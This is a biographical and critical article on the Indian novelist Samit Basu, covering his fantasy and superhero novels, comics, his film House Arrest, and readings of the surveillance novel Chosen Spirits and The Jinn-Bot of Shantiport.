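# Samit Basu: Indian novelist, comics writer and filmmaker

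## Career from Kolkata: fantasy, superheroes, comics and film

Samit Basu is an Indian novelist who writes in English and has also worked in comics, film, television and journalism. Born in Kolkata (then Calcutta) on 14 December 1979, he made his name in India in his early twenties with a fantasy trilogy, and reached British and American readers in 2012 and 2013 with a superhero novel. Most of his books are speculative fiction, which includes science fiction, fantasy and superhero stories. His recent novels are about invented technologies and who controls them. *Chosen Spirits* (2020) is about surveillance in near-future Delhi, *The Jinn-Bot of Shantiport* (2023) is set in a far-future city with thinking machines, and *The Pictures of Darpan Ray* (2026) is about AI copies of film stars.

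Basu took a degree in economics at Presidency College in Kolkata, then entered the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad, one of India's leading business schools, but dropped out to write his first novel. In an interview with Lakshana Palat, in *Stories off-script*, he called the turn to writing a "quarter life rebellion" and said he had picked the most impractical career possible. He later studied broadcasting and documentary film-making at the University of Westminster in London. He told the film writer Beth Watkins (2013), in *It Started Out Being A Book That Obeyed The Laws of Physics*, that good comics had been scarce in India when he was growing up and that he discovered them as a master's student in the UK.

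### The GameWorld trilogy

Penguin India published all three GameWorld novels: *The Simoqin Prophecies*, *The Manticore's Secret* (2005) and *The Unwaba Revelations* (2007). The first begins with two prophecies made before a great war two centuries in the past. One foretells the return of Danh-Gem, a rakshas (a kind of demon in Hindu myth), and the other a hero who will rise against him.

The Chief Civilian, who rules the city of Kol, sets out to create a hero. Agents from Kol rescue Asvin, a prince whose own guards are about to execute him, and the Chief Civilian sends him to a tutor and then on a series of quests, where he gains a reputation and some magical weapons. Meanwhile, a young man named Kirin learns that he is over two hundred years old and belongs to a vanished people, the ravians. A magical book instructs him to join the followers of Danh-Gem, a rakshas, and then kill him. When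 Danh-Gem finally appears, he reveals that he is Kirin's father, much as in *Star Wars*. Kirin takes the throne as Dark Lord himself to prevent the followers from starting their war.

The books draw on a mix of traditions. Rakshases and vanars (the monkey people of the *Ramayana*) share the world with manticores, dragons, trolls, a centauress and a wandering knight. The unwaba, a chameleon from Zulu tradition, narrates the third book. Basu told Watkins that a major aspect of the first book was displaying his influences and showing how stories blend into one another.

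Critics mostly enjoyed the trilogy. The Hindu's interviewer remembered the debut for its inventiveness and its mixture of Greek myth, literary allusion and zany humour. Devangshu Datta, reviewing the third volume in *Outlook*, found that it leaned on Tolkien and Terry Pratchett for its format and borrowed from the *Ramayana*, George Lucas and H. P. Lovecraft, among others. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Basu, Samit* praised the trilogy's exuberant reworking of fantasy's standard materials "through an Indian lens". The trilogy also appears to have sold well, though the word "bestselling" comes from Basu's agents and the *Bio* page on his website, which give no figures.

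According to the biographical note that Basu supplied for SFFWorld's *Interview with Samit Basu* in 2012, his first book, *The Simoqin Prophecies*, marked "the beginning of Indian English fantasy writing". Almost the same words introduce him in Reader Dad's *An Interview With Samit Basu* (2012) and in the biography on IMDb's *Samit Basu* page. All three appear to come from one author's note rather than from separate judgements. The Hindu's interviewer wrote that people had hailed him as India's first fantasy writer, but did not name anyone who had.

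Rokeya Sakhawat Hossain published *Sultana's Dream*, a fantasy in English about a country run by women, in 1905, and Salman Rushdie's *Haroun and the Sea of Stories* came out in 1990, so the claim is not literally true. Basu made a more modest and defensible claim to Gautham Shenoy (2017) in *‘No poster and no flag’*, that *Simoqin*'s success with Indian critics and buyers opened the way for more science fiction and fantasy in the country. The SF Encyclopedia similarly credits the trilogy with helping to make him one of the leading voices of Indian genre fiction this century.

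Sources give different dates for Basu's debut. His biographical notes, including the one in Clarion West's *Q&A* (2023), date it to 2003, while catalogues list 15 January 2004. Basu himself gave 2003 to Shenoy but 2004 in his 2019 Scroll.in interview, *If there’s one successful sci-fi movie, there will be 20 more*. According to his SFFWorld note, he was 23 at the time, which fits only 2003 because he turned 24 in December 2003.

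### *Turbulence* and *Resistance*

After three long books in an invented world, Basu wanted to write about places he had been. *Turbulence* is set in the Indian subcontinent and London in the summer of 2009, when he began writing it. According to Watkins's interview, he worked in the middle of Delhi with the phone and the internet on, whereas he had shut himself up in Calcutta to write the trilogy. He meant the book to obey the laws of physics, but the noise and colour of the Indian settings kept overwhelming his characters, and he had to strengthen their abilities to make them stand out.

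In *Turbulence*, the passengers on a flight from London to Delhi discover within days that they have extraordinary abilities that match what each of them most wanted. Vir, an Indian Air Force pilot, can fly. Uzma, a British-Pakistani actress hoping for a Bollywood career, becomes irresistibly charismatic. Tia, who had dreamt of living other lives, can split into several bodies and live them. Jai, who wants to conquer the world by military force, becomes indestructible. The passengers do not know what happened to them or why, and they have little time to find out because other superhumans are already hunting them.

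Aman Sen, the hero, is smart and ambitious but getting nowhere, which he blames on a lack of connections. His wish for connections comes true as a pun when he gains the power to control every communication network, including the internet. This description comes from Basu's own summary for SFFWorld, and Watkins, who had read the book, described the power in the same terms. She also saw a drawback, since Aman at times knows far too much, and she found him close to paralysed over how to get from what he can do to what he should do.

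In *Turbulence*, Aman wants to use the group's powers against corporations, corrupt officials and religious fanatics, and to help people without food, electricity or schools. Each step that helps some people harms others. Basu told Barbra Dillon (2013), at the time of the American release, that superheroes in American comics generally protect the world as it is, while he was writing about a region that needed drastic change. He also complained to Watkins that people in the genre use incredible powers for trivial tasks. He said that anyone can fix the world on Twitter, and that the novel is about how hard the job would be for someone who could really try.

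In a 2013 interview, Basu described what it was like to write a novel while connected to the internet. In the age of Facebook and Twitter, he said, "everything is live. Everything is performance". The remark loosely anticipates *Chosen Spirits*, published seven years later, whose world he built around people who broadcast their lives for a living.

*Turbulence* was published in India in 2010, then by Titan Books in the UK on 6 July 2012 and in the US in the summer of 2013. The staggered releases have caused some confusion. Catalogues that list only the Titan edition date the book to 2012, and a Publishers Weekly reviewer, in *Books by Samit Basu and Complete Book Reviews*, called it Basu's debut when it was his fifth novel. Titan published the sequel, *Resistance*, in 2013. It is set eleven years later (Basu's figure; Publishers Weekly's reviewer counted twelve), in a world that has had to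 get used to superhumans. Basu called *Turbulence* the Superman book of the pair and *Resistance* the Batman book.

Reviews of *Turbulence* were mostly warm. *Wired*'s GeekDad section gave it a Goldenbot award as one of the books of 2012. Publishers Weekly's reviewer thought that it "probably looked great in outline" but that very little happened in front of its flashy pop-culture backdrop, and liked the sequel much better. The British reception mattered most to Basu. He told Watkins that those were the best reviews he had ever had, from people who knew comics and genre fiction well, and that they made him feel he fitted in, which he had never felt in India even though his books had always sold there. He also thinks the sale affected other writers, telling Shenoy that an author living in India could now have an international career with something other than literary fiction.

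### Comics and children's books

Basu began his comics work at Virgin Comics, where he took over writing *Devi*, a series by the film director Shekhar Kapur, for issues 3 to 10. He co-wrote the graphic novel *Untouchable* (2010) with Mike Carey, the British writer of *Lucifer* and *X-Men*. His solo work *UnHoli* is an episodic zombie comedy set in and around New Delhi. He told The Hindu that a zombie graphic novel, very probably *UnHoli*, was the only deadline he had ever missed, because the artists kept disappearing. Asked why he chose zombies, he said India was the perfect place for them because it had so many people. He also wrote *Local Monsters* (2013), about six immigrant monsters who share a house in Delhi.

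For younger readers, he has written *Terror on the Titanic* (2010), an alternate-history adventure, and the three *Adventures of Stoob* books (2014 to 2016), about a Delhi schoolboy.

### Screenwriting and *House Arrest*

Producers approached Basu many times about adapting his novels, he told Palat, but he thought it a bad idea because the books ran to about 500 pages and would have needed a production on the scale of *Game of Thrones*. He began writing scripts himself to protect the stories. By his count he wrote more than a hundred screenplays, but he had trouble getting them made.

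Basu had difficulty getting *Turbulence* adapted for film. Producers had asked about the rights soon after the Indian edition came out, but when he pitched an adaptation, they kept asking who would write it. According to Basu's interview with Scroll.in, he told them he had written the book and was already writing the script, but they still could not imagine anyone making a film of the story.

The project that did get made was a small one, *House Arrest*, which Basu wrote between 2012 and 2014 as a story that would fit in one flat. He hoped to tell his own kind of story without scaring producers off, but they turned it down, although the actor Ali Fazal was interested early. It went ahead only after Netflix arrived in India and widened the range of films that audiences could see. Basu wrote the story and screenplay, and Shashanka Ghosh, an established director who had read Basu's first novel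 in 2004, wrote the dialogue. They directed the film together, and Netflix released it on 15 November 2019.

Fazal plays Karan, who quit his job after his wife's betrayal and has not left his Delhi flat for months, apparently content. Then a neighbour leaves a large package with him, and a journalist, Saira (Shriya Pilgaonkar), arrives to find out about his life. The package turns out to be dangerous, and the film moves through romantic comedy and crime thriller without leaving the flat. Basu drew on reports of *hikikomori*, the Japanese term for people who withdraw into their rooms for long periods, and on his own habits as a novelist who mostly stays at home. In Koimoi's *Co-Director Samit Basu On House Arrest*, he said that early drafts spent more time on the theme, and that much of his work was learning that experienced Bollywood colleagues needed a story with less thought and more movement.

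The film's reception is hard to judge from the coverage at the time. Republic World's *House Arrest* reported rave reviews from all quarters but quoted none of them, so that claim deserves little weight. The SF Encyclopedia mentioned the film only as the end point of Basu's Bollywood years, adding that his return to genre fiction was worth the wait.

### Genre and the Indian market

By then Basu had spent some fifteen years explaining to interviewers what sort of writer he was. He grew up with bookshops that did not shelve by genre, and learned only after publishing that fantasy and science fiction were supposed to be separate. When the Indian press called him a science fiction author because of a fantasy novel, he tried to correct them, failed, and started writing science fiction to feel less of a fraud. In the Clarion West interview he called genre a way of describing a work, whereas American,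 British and Japanese publishing treat it as a separate territory. Definitions irritate him mainly when people use them to exclude others.

He is also wary that foreign readers may want an Indian novelist to explain India. He told Watkins that any book he had read that tried to do so had bored or annoyed him, and usually both.

Basu gave his fullest explanation of why India makes so few science fiction films in an interview with Scroll.in. He argued that the industry avoids risk and spends its big budgets on the *Ramayana* and the *Mahabharata*, for which producers assume a ready audience. He estimated that the two epics account for 80% of expensive productions in this area, which seems to be an insider's guess. Producers who do try science fiction, he said, tend to fall back on the mainstream Bollywood rhythm of songs, romance and action, which doesn't suit the genre. He traced both problems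 to the lack of a readership. In the US or Japan, a novel or manga gains fans who then call for a film, whereas in India a star decides to play a mythological hero and the production is built around that star.

Basu tells of a television network that was considering a miniseries about a popular Indian comic-book character. The executives told him it was too Western. When he pointed out that the setting and mythology were entirely Indian, they agreed, but said it was too logical.

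Basu said the success of *Baahubali*, S. S. Rajamouli's two-part fantasy epic of 2015 and 2017, helped people who wanted to make mythological films or vaguely nationalistic period pieces, but not him, because he wanted to make neither. He thought a single science fiction hit would bring twenty imitations, though he could not see where the hit would come from.

He described a similar circular problem in the book trade. Publishers in India bring out a fair amount of science fiction, he told Shenoy, but nobody puts effort into selling it, so the books disappear and publishers reject the next batch. Other countries have a community of conventions, magazines and specialist editors that supports new writers. He called India's position a "dragon-egg situation", in which too few good books appear regularly to sustain such a community, partly because the community doesn't exist.

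Retellings of Hindu epics sell very well, but Basu considers them separate from other Indian science fiction and fantasy. In a 2020 interview with The Week, *SFF in India still in early-growth stage*, he attributed their success to the wider rise of majoritarian religious nationalism and said it had little to do with genre publishing. General publishers release the other books as a branch of literary fiction, for a much smaller market. He thought the field could be mapped only when major houses were publishing about twenty such books a year.

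Basu has a personal stake in this argument, and his own career only partly supports it. He conceded to The Week that acceptance in India had never been much of a problem for him, perhaps because his first novel was lucky enough to do well. His complaint has considerable support when it comes to film, where a popular trilogy and a superhero novel with an international publisher still got him only one romantic comedy set in a flat.

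### Teaching, juries and essays

Since 2020 Basu has worked mainly on novels. He told Clarion West, an American organisation that runs workshops for writers of speculative fiction, that switching between media was fun but burned him out. He has also taught a good deal, including on Clarion West's six-week summer course, where he first taught in 2023. He had no mentors himself when he started out, and he advised that year's students to treat all writing advice, including his own, with caution.

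In 2025 he became the lead instructor of Clarion West's first Novel Writing Workshop. Twelve students from India, the US, Canada, Australia and Turkey met online every week for nine months, aiming to finish a first draft (Clarion West, 2025). Karen Lord took over for the second workshop in 2026.

Basu also sat on the fiction jury of the 2026 Crossword Book Awards, one of India's longer-running literary prizes, alongside the novelists Anuja Chauhan and Manju Kapur. Juries in five categories chose 25 finalists from a longlist of 50, according to Odisha Diary's *Crossword Book Awards 2026 Announces Jury Shortlist for 20th Edition* (2026). In the same year MIT Press published an annotated edition of Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* with essays on spaceflight past and future, including one by Basu. Penguin Random House's *From the Earth to the Moon* also lists the novelists Malka Older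 and Adam Roberts among the contributors. Basu writes a newsletter, *Duck of Dystopia*, which he started in the months before *Chosen Spirits* appeared.

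## Surveillance in the near-future Delhi of Chosen Spirits

*Chosen Spirits* is set in Delhi about ten years after its publication, among people whose tattoos, phones and kitchen appliances collect data on them. Simon & Schuster India published the novel in April 2020, and it was shortlisted for that year's JCB Prize, described as India's biggest literary award in Basu's biographical note for a 2022 Q&A with Marshal Zeringue. Tordotcom, an American science fiction imprint, published a revised version as *The City Inside* in June 2022.

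The two leads knew each other as children. Bijoyini "Joey" Roy, 25, is a Reality Controller who produces the Flow, or life livestream, of her ex-boyfriend Indi. His stream has made him a celebrity, known as a Flowstar. Rudra Gupta is the unwanted younger son of a family that grew rich on dubious body-modification clinics, and he has spent years playing games in a cheap flat in an immigrant neighbourhood. They meet again at the funeral rites for Rudra's father, a scene included in *Meet Rudra in an Excerpt From The City Inside by Samit Basu* (Basu, 2022). Rudra's brother Rohit has arranged a job for him with Chopra, a well-connected propagandist, and Rudra slowly realises that he would be working on a slavery app. Joey interrupts to say that Rudra has already accepted a job with her. This is untrue, but he asks her to make the offer real.

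The old title, *Chosen Spirits*, came from an Urdu poem about Delhi. Basu told Zeringue that his agent thought it too spiritual for a book that Americans would read as dystopian or cyberpunk. In *When Is A Dystopia Just The Real World?*, Basu described the revision as a large rewrite that worked the events of 2020 and 2021 into the backstory. The American edition also gained a final chapter called "Deleted Scenes" (Wolfe, 2022, *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews The City Inside by Samit Basu*).

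In the 2020 text, which Jaideep Unudurti quoted in a review for The Hindu, the people at a social gathering include a cognitive linguist and a memorial monument optimiser. The 2022 rewrite replaces them with a portable crematorium arranger and a viral mutation futurist. It also has the residents' association note troublemakers in a security app instead of its ledgers.

### How the surveillance works

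The smartatt is a smart tattoo on the wrist. It tracks hormones and stress levels for Narad, a personal AI assistant named after a wandering sage of Hindu myth, according to Ruchira Mandal's *Review of Chosen Spirits/The City Inside*. Narad can start the coffee maker, order food or book a therapist. It also sends reports to doctors, according to Open Magazine's *The Future is Now*. Even toothbrushes watch and listen. Joey tries to explain to her parents that their own house now does the spying that people used to do. She thinks the data goes to the government, corporations, foreign states, religious bodies, gangs, hackers and sometimes other algorithms.

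In the opening chapter, available on Macmillan's website, Joey encounters most of this system in a few minutes during her Sunday run. She notices a kolam, a decorative floor pattern, chalked beside a manhole cover. She checks that the nearest park camera is broken, photographs the pattern and uploads it to a decoder app. The pattern is an invitation to a protest against a slum clearance, and the app rates the potential for bloodshed as extremely high.

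Her smartatt registers the shock and pulses. She rubs her wrist to cancel the alert, but Narad has already activated on her phone. It is tracking her location in the park near her parents' house, her step count and the infection risk. It offers stress-relief exercises, then yoga. When she refuses both, it schedules dog videos for every half-hour.

Narad treats Joey's reaction to the protest as a health problem because the device measures stress but not its cause. Nobody has ordered her to stay away. In *Meet Joey in an Excerpt From The City Inside by Samit Basu* (Basu, 2022), she is watching news of a farmers' march on her headset the next day when a wave of abusive comments makes her angry. The smartatt sends a rage alert, and the headset starts playing happy videos. Joey does the same for her parents, switching the television to a puppy adoption show when they begin a dangerous argument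 about politics at home.

Fear also keeps people quiet. As she leaves for work, Joey sees her neighbourhood's private militia herding ragged families out of the estate. She knows better than to ask where they are going, because the residents' association would note her concern in its app. She has watched other Reality Controllers and Flowstars lose their jobs after taking a stand online or attending a protest, even a permitted one. No one punished them directly, but their careers faded. Some websites with inspiring protest photographs are traps that record who visits.

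### What Flows do

Flows distract a mass audience much as Narad distracts Joey, and they are just as tailored. Joey's professional secret is that she gives every fan a different version of Indi. Each weekday, his crew, which includes body doubles and people who play games for him, records at least a week's worth of activity, which Joey's team then customises to each viewer's interests. Most fans follow a sitcom about his friendships, while others believe he is a serious gamer or a visual artist. When he films his social life in a bar, his writers sit at the other tables disguised as extras and send lines to his smartglasses.

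Sponsorship is one means of persuasion in the novel. A Finnish company has developed Tavata, a smartatt upgrade that measures a wearer's attraction to and compatibility with anyone they meet, and signals consent without words. For India, the company wants a version that alerts a committed partner if the wearer is intimate with someone else, and that checks compatibility only within "acceptable" communities. Joey immediately sees the danger that families could use the upgrade to screen matches by religion or caste and to rule out same-sex ones, since most children get their first smartatt from their parents.

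Joey refuses to promote it. Then Radha, one of her company's funders, promises bonuses for everyone and tells her to look at the number, and Joey settles for some say over diversity in casting. Her team launches the product by having Indi choose a girlfriend live on his Flow, with his attraction scores visible to the audience. The launch is the book's clearest example of how control spreads, because it presents a family's power over whom its children marry as a dating show, and Joey produces it knowing exactly what it is for.

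Flowstars are no safer from the system than their fans. Nikhil, an investor, wants to own Indi's digital identity, and Indi at first turns him down. Then a recording of Indi sexually assaulting a make-up artist mysteriously appears on a rival's stream, and Indi signs with Nikhil to save his career. Mandal observes that justice for the woman is forgotten during the damage control.

### Smart trackers and crude ones

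Wealth changes how people experience surveillance, and the richest can fake what it records. Rudra's family pays an employee to live as his proxy and walk his ten thousand steps a day. Online, Rudra appears to be a success who has spent five years at Harvard, though he has actually been in his flat. The farmers Joey watches on her headset have no such option. They queue for searches and face scans, and some already have data implants in their necks.

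Zaria Salam, an investigative journalist, has uncovered a plan to force brain implants on the poor. According to a passage Jain quotes in *Religious Xenophobia and Casteism in India’s Futures in Dystopian Fiction*, the implants would identify and measure people, vote for them in sham elections, and eventually become their only source of education, income and entertainment. The implants would also make it more efficient to sell poor people's bodies.

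Chopra contributes a secret social credit system. India's first attempt failed in the early 2020s because it let everyone rate everyone else publicly, which led to online mobs and revenge killings. The new version will score each citizen automatically on every purchase, movement, message and displayed emotion. Citizens will never learn their scores, and only people with Chopra's connections will be able to look them up.

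### Basu's account, and the "best case"

Basu gave his fullest account of these ideas in *Dystopia is here*, an interview with Aditya Mani Jha (2020) published in the first months of the pandemic. He said that authoritarian states grab people's data, while neoliberal ones trick people into giving it up, and that India has both. New technology also strengthens the watch that families and local authorities have kept over people for centuries. He predicted "extreme privacy loss, data-tracker bands, and then on-body tracking."

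Basu expected the burden of surveillance to fall unevenly, with the privileged getting trackers with AI assistants and the poor having crude ones embedded in their bodies. He thought that how much people worry about surveillance depends on how close they are to those who run it, since the rules do not apply above a certain level. He also doubted that surveillance would hold anyone's attention for long when they also had unemployment, pollution, water shortages and pandemics to worry about. Asked how much of the novel's politics was already true, he said he had no inside information and would rather not know.

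The residents' association's surveillance in *The City Inside* has a close counterpart in India today, though on phones rather than under the skin. Gated housing estates control entry with apps such as MyGate and NoBrokerHood, which residents use to approve visitors and rate maids and drivers. Tandon and Rathi (2024) argue in *The Platform Economy’s Gatekeeping of Class and Caste Dominance in Urban India* that these apps build on inequalities of caste and income and give them a new form as data.

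Basu nevertheless described the book in his author's note as "a best-case scenario". He meant this partly as a forecast, since he thought the real future would probably be a lot worse. He told Zeringue that he meant the novel to be only a very small exaggeration of present-day India. Many of the worst things in it are drawn from real life. In his essay for the American release, he said that he had built its world from news and non-fiction, and had used only technology that already existed at least as a prototype.

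Basu also called the book anti-dystopian. He argued that dystopia depends on distance, because readers enjoy a guilty thrill at faraway horrors while ignoring those nearby. People who live in a place cannot see it as dystopian, he said, because they also fall in love and go to work there. He therefore tried to make the setting feel close and leave room for hope. In the novel, Zaria makes the argument about distance more angrily, to an American who has called their times dystopian.

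The label did not catch on. Nearly every reviewer called the novel dystopian, and Basu readily agreed when his American publishers asked to do the same. The forecast is hard to judge before 2030. The claim about hope is based mostly on the ending, where Joey starts a new company for Flowstars from marginalised groups.

### Surveillance capitalism and caste

Most scholars who write about the novel start from surveillance capitalism, Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economy that turns people's behaviour into data and uses it to predict and influence them for profit. Mandal applies the idea directly to Joey's home, which she compares with the Aware Home, a Georgia Tech project of about 2000 that filled a house with sensors on the assumption that the residents would own the data. In Basu's Delhi, the data belongs to almost everyone except the residents. Mandal also thinks Basu goes further than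 Zuboff, because the watchers in the novel use the data to maintain an unjust order as well as to sell things.

Mandal follows Zuboff in locating real power in networks of smart devices more than in armies and weapons. That describes Joey's life well, but not the slum near her parents' house, which police and a builders' militia are clearing by force. Zuboff also tends to write as if surveillance capitalism affected everyone in much the same way, but in the novel one person's tattoo suggests yoga while another's implant helps someone sell him. Companies share control with residents' associations, militias, godmen and families, who all watch people and demand loyalty, and everyone needs a protector among them.

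The essay *When Fiction Knows Us Better Than Technology* similarly concludes that surveillance capitalism is never culturally neutral, and that digital inequalities often reinforce older hierarchies instead of replacing them.

The oldest of those hierarchies in India is caste, the hereditary ranking that places Brahmins at the top and Dalits, formerly called untouchables, outside and below it. Priteegandha Naik centres her reading of the novel on caste in *Exploring Dalit-Futurism in Caste-Flavored Techno-Scientific Worlds*, using Dalit futurism as a method for studying how caste changes in imagined technological worlds. She argues that the novel's upper-caste businessmen build their prejudices into the technologies they sell.

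Her main example is the "access-caste Brahmin", Basu's term for people like Chopra who have turned inherited connections into direct contact with power. She links it to the alliance between Brahmin journalists and merchant-caste owners that B. R. Ambedkar, the great critic of caste, saw in Indian newspapers. Marginalised people first used the Flowverse, the platform that carries Flows, to make themselves heard, and then upper-caste companies took it over. (Naik sets the novel in the 2050s, which cannot be right, because Joey was fifteen during the citizenship protests of 2019 and 2020.)

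Jain agrees that caste survives the new technology but gives more weight to money. He points to Rohit's description of Delhi as a city of seven walls, which data can now map by markers of class such as how many therapists work nearby. Someone with enough money or influence can get through the next wall. Rohit also tells his brother, who has never needed to know his own caste, "We might not believe in caste, but caste believes in us."

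Naik and Jain disagree more sharply about who might change things. Naik looks to E-Klav, an anonymous Dalit artist who uses a drone to vandalise a giant statue of the god Hanuman, and Desibryde, an underground porn star who performs in the masks of gods and religious leaders. She reads their work as the beginnings of a counter-culture based on Ambedkar's ideas. Jain finds the solution in Joey's plan to recruit Muslim, Dalit, disabled and LGBTQIA+ Flowstars, along with crews and managers from the same groups. The plot supports Naik's reading better, since E-Klav refuses to work with upper-caste liberals like Joey. Joey herself says the people who listen to these new stars will need more experience and less privilege than she has.

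### Objections to the novel

Reviewers disagreed over whether Basu explains too much or too little. Unudurti complained of "some clumsy exposition dumps", though he admired the steady build-up of detail. The reviewer at Fantasy Literature had no idea what was going on for the first 22 pages. Wolfe thought some readers might reasonably wonder when the plot would start. Basu told Zeringue that he had thrown away the first 7,000 words and started again.

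Basu has a better defence of the slow plot. In *The City Inside*, a Den of Geek article that his American publisher sponsored, he said he had realised that he wanted this story to end with the event that normally starts one. Most heroes overcome their reluctance in the first act, but Joey and Rudra take the whole book. This explains the pace but not the exposition.

The choice of two well-off leads drew a more serious complaint. In her Strange Horizons review, Ishita Singh found it frustrating to see this world only through Joey while so many other threads went unexplored. Basu replied to this kind of criticism in several places. He told Den of Geek that as soon as he looked even slightly below Joey's class, the story became one of physical survival, which felt exploitative for him to write.

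Singh herself gave another answer. She thought the book's warning was aimed less at the religious right than at comfortable liberals who have benefited from other people's exclusion, and a satire of such people has to spend time with them. Strange Horizons also published a conversation about Delhi in which two critics who grew up there, Subramanian and Bhatia (2020), discussed the novel. Basu's own page for the book, *Chosen Spirits*, quotes the magazine's praise for his careful portrayal of class.

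Singh also noticed that, for the first time in Basu's fiction, the action happens offstage. Rudra and Zaria have their smartatts removed at Cyber Bazaar, a market for pirated technology, and go off to fight the powerful, but the book does not follow them. Basu had planned a longer story that ran to the middle of the century. He told Den of Geek that the more he thought about it, the more artificial it seemed to have heroes hack an evil corporation and save the day, when the problems had existed for millennia.

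That is a good reason to leave out a victory, but a weaker one to leave out the people trying to win. Singh says these people include Raja, who works at Cyber Bazaar, and his girlfriend Laxmi, the Roy family's domestic worker. Joey has known Laxmi for years, mostly as someone who sends her lists of young men who need jobs.

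## Thinking machines and wishes in The Jinn-Bot of Shantiport

*The Jinn-Bot of Shantiport*, which Tordotcom published in October 2023, follows a family trying to overthrow the rulers of its city, the kind of people *Chosen Spirits* did not follow. In *A Multimedia Artist in an Ever-changing World* (Marino, 2023), Basu says that after the realities of the Delhi book he wanted to write a fun adventure, but one that still dealt with several themes. He moved the story of Aladdin to a far-future city and replaced the magic with alien technology. The novel was a finalist for the 2023 Goodreads Choice Awards, and Tor Publishing Group lists it as a finalist for the 2024 Locus and Dragon awards.

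Shantiport, once a rich capital and a gateway to the stars, is now a slowly sinking colonial backwater on a planet that everyone believes is about to end, though nobody knows how. People with money are leaving. A Goodreads reviewer from Kolkata recognised her home town in *The Jinn-Bot of Shantiport* and enjoyed the Bengali puns. *Shanti* means "peace", for instance, but in English the name also suggests a shanty town. The main square, ringed with giant advertising screens, is called Dekho Plaza, and *dekho* means "look".

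### Bador and Moku

Bots in Shantiport are robots with minds of their own. They do everything from rearranging shops to fighting in tournaments, and most humans treat them as second-class citizens. Lina's parents built Bador, a small monkey-bot, and he and Lina think of each other as brother and sister. From behind he could pass for a live monkey, but he has a flat metal face and screens for eyes, which show emojis. In a crowd he has to remember to switch on his simulated breathing. He is tough enough to spend a night and a morning at the bottom of a river with hostile crocodile bots. His family mostly sends him to fetch things, but he wants to win the city's bot-fighting tournament and then leave to become a space hero.

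Moku narrates the novel, but a new reader can't know this at first. Basu writes most of the opening chapter as if from outside the story, following Bador through the square and reporting his moods. Then Bador tells his sister, Lina, to meet Moku and looks directly at the narrator, who says "me" for the first time and is as confused as anyone. Moku is a flying disc a little larger than a human head, which Bador has recovered from a sunken container. A shimmer hides him, and Lina can see him only after he has scanned her body, found the implants in her eyes and given them permission.

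Moku is a story-bot who, according to Brett's (2025) *Review of The Jinn-Bot of Shantiport*, composes a biography from his user's history, social surroundings and stream of thought. His user, Bador, wants a chronicler to help make him famous. The job resembles Joey's work on Indi's Flow, except that Moku has no say in what happens. A reader on NetGalley's page for *The Jinn-Bot of Shantiport* described him as an AI ordered to record events and not interfere.

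Moku can do much more than his job requires. Library Journal's reviewer noted that he can deactivate surveillance bots, an ability the siblings quickly put to use. But he has limited insight into the people he writes about. Bador soon blocks Moku from reading his mind, and Lina, who has lived under observation all her life, has learned to keep her face blank. Moku has to guess their motives from their actions, and as he does so, he forms opinions and starts taking sides.

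This choice of narrator divided readers. Several complained that it kept them at a distance from Lina and Bador, and Publishers Weekly's reviewer (2023) thought both could be better developed. One Goodreads reviewer defended the choice, suggesting that the characters may look one-dimensional because the bot is still working them out. That explanation suits a machine new to the city, but readers still spend the early chapters with people they barely know.

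### The city's rulers

The Tiger Clan invaded and took over Shantiport. Blogcritics' *The Jin-bot of Shan’tiport* describes it as a sort of political party, run like a business, with branches around the world. The Clan governs badly and is planning to leave before the predicted doom arrives. A trade embargo has let criminal factions grow powerful. The Clan still keeps the city under surveillance with a menagerie of drones.

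The first chapter shows how Lina and Bador get around surveillance. Once an hour, a shop on the square rearranges its displays to follow the evening's trends, and its cameras and guard bots go on standby until they receive new settings. At that moment Lina runs up in an orange hood, bumps into Bador and falls over. He helps her up, apologises, and slips her the location of an abandoned house. She swaps suits with a friend and makes her own way there. They can't call each other because rogue intelligences from an old cyberwar remain in the voice networks and attack the implants of anyone who makes a private call.

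The Clan has reason to watch them. In *Dance Monkey*, Nicoll (2023) explains that both parents opposed its rule and that the father, Darkak, vanished ten years before the story begins. The authorities had suspected him of joining the resistance and smuggling alien technology. The mother, Zohra, lives under close watch. Lina drives a tour bus and has orders to stay inconspicuous, but her parents planned her life as a revolutionary before she was born.

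The other great power is Shakun Antim, the city's tech billionaire, who claims to be an old comrade of Lina's father. He believes Lina is the key to finding an alien treasure her father hid, and he forces her to retrieve it. The treasure is the jinn-bot. Mahvesh Murad, who lives in Karachi, wrote in Reactor's *A Tale as Old as Time* (2023) that anyone from a major city on the subcontinent would know this situation, in which rival powers quarrel in public but always cooperate in the end.

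### Three wishes

The jinn-bot is shaped like a lamp, and whoever holds the lamp gets three wishes. The limit exists because unregistered users get only a "free trial period", according to Charlie Jane Anders's Washington Post review, which Basu's page for *The Jinn-Bot of Shantiport* quotes. A holder who also has a certain ring gets unlimited wishes. Lina has been looking for that ring since the start of the book.

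The arrangement combines two versions of the tale. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, Aladdin has a ring and a lamp, each with its own jinn, and no limit of three wishes. The 1992 Disney film limits its genie to three. In Basu's version, the limit applies to the trial but not to the full product. His love of Aladdin predates the film, according to Semel in *Exclusive Interview*.

Brett describes the jinn-bot's power as a nearly boundless ability to manipulate technological reality. That covers almost everything in a city where people's eyes and suits and their rulers' weapons all depend on technology. The rules for turning a request into a result are harder to follow. One Goodreads reviewer who enjoyed the book called this aspect "very confusing and arbitrary". Another complained that Basu never really explains how a device capable of toppling governments would set up new ones.

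Lina and Zohra both want a just and orderly Shantiport, but they disagree over what to ask the jinn-bot for. Zohra would use it cautiously, for small advantages that attract little attention, and leave people to agree on the rest. Lina thinks this would waste it. She wants to give it the problems that people have failed to solve for millennia, and to act while she can, without waiting for everyone to stop arguing.

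Zohra replies that the jinn-bot is an unknown technology, not a magic wand, and that nobody knows what its interests are. She then lists what a good society needs, including self-government, nonviolence and the widest possible participation, and says, "Tech cannot give us that, no foreign intelligence can".

If Lina wished for a self-governing city, the jinn-bot could perhaps ground the drones, disarm the Tiger Clan and empty Antim's accounts. But the citizens would not have governed themselves if an alien machine imposed a new order at one woman's request, however fair the result. Zohra's objection would hold even if the jinn-bot were perfectly obedient. Lina's best answer is that waiting also harms people, because the city is sinking.

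The limit of three wishes makes small wishes look like a waste, but it also makes a large mistake more serious, since undoing it would take another wish. The ring would remove that problem but create a worse one, because one person would then have unlimited power for as long as they kept two small objects. Aman in *Turbulence* had a similar problem with power, but his power was part of him, whereas anyone could steal the lamp.

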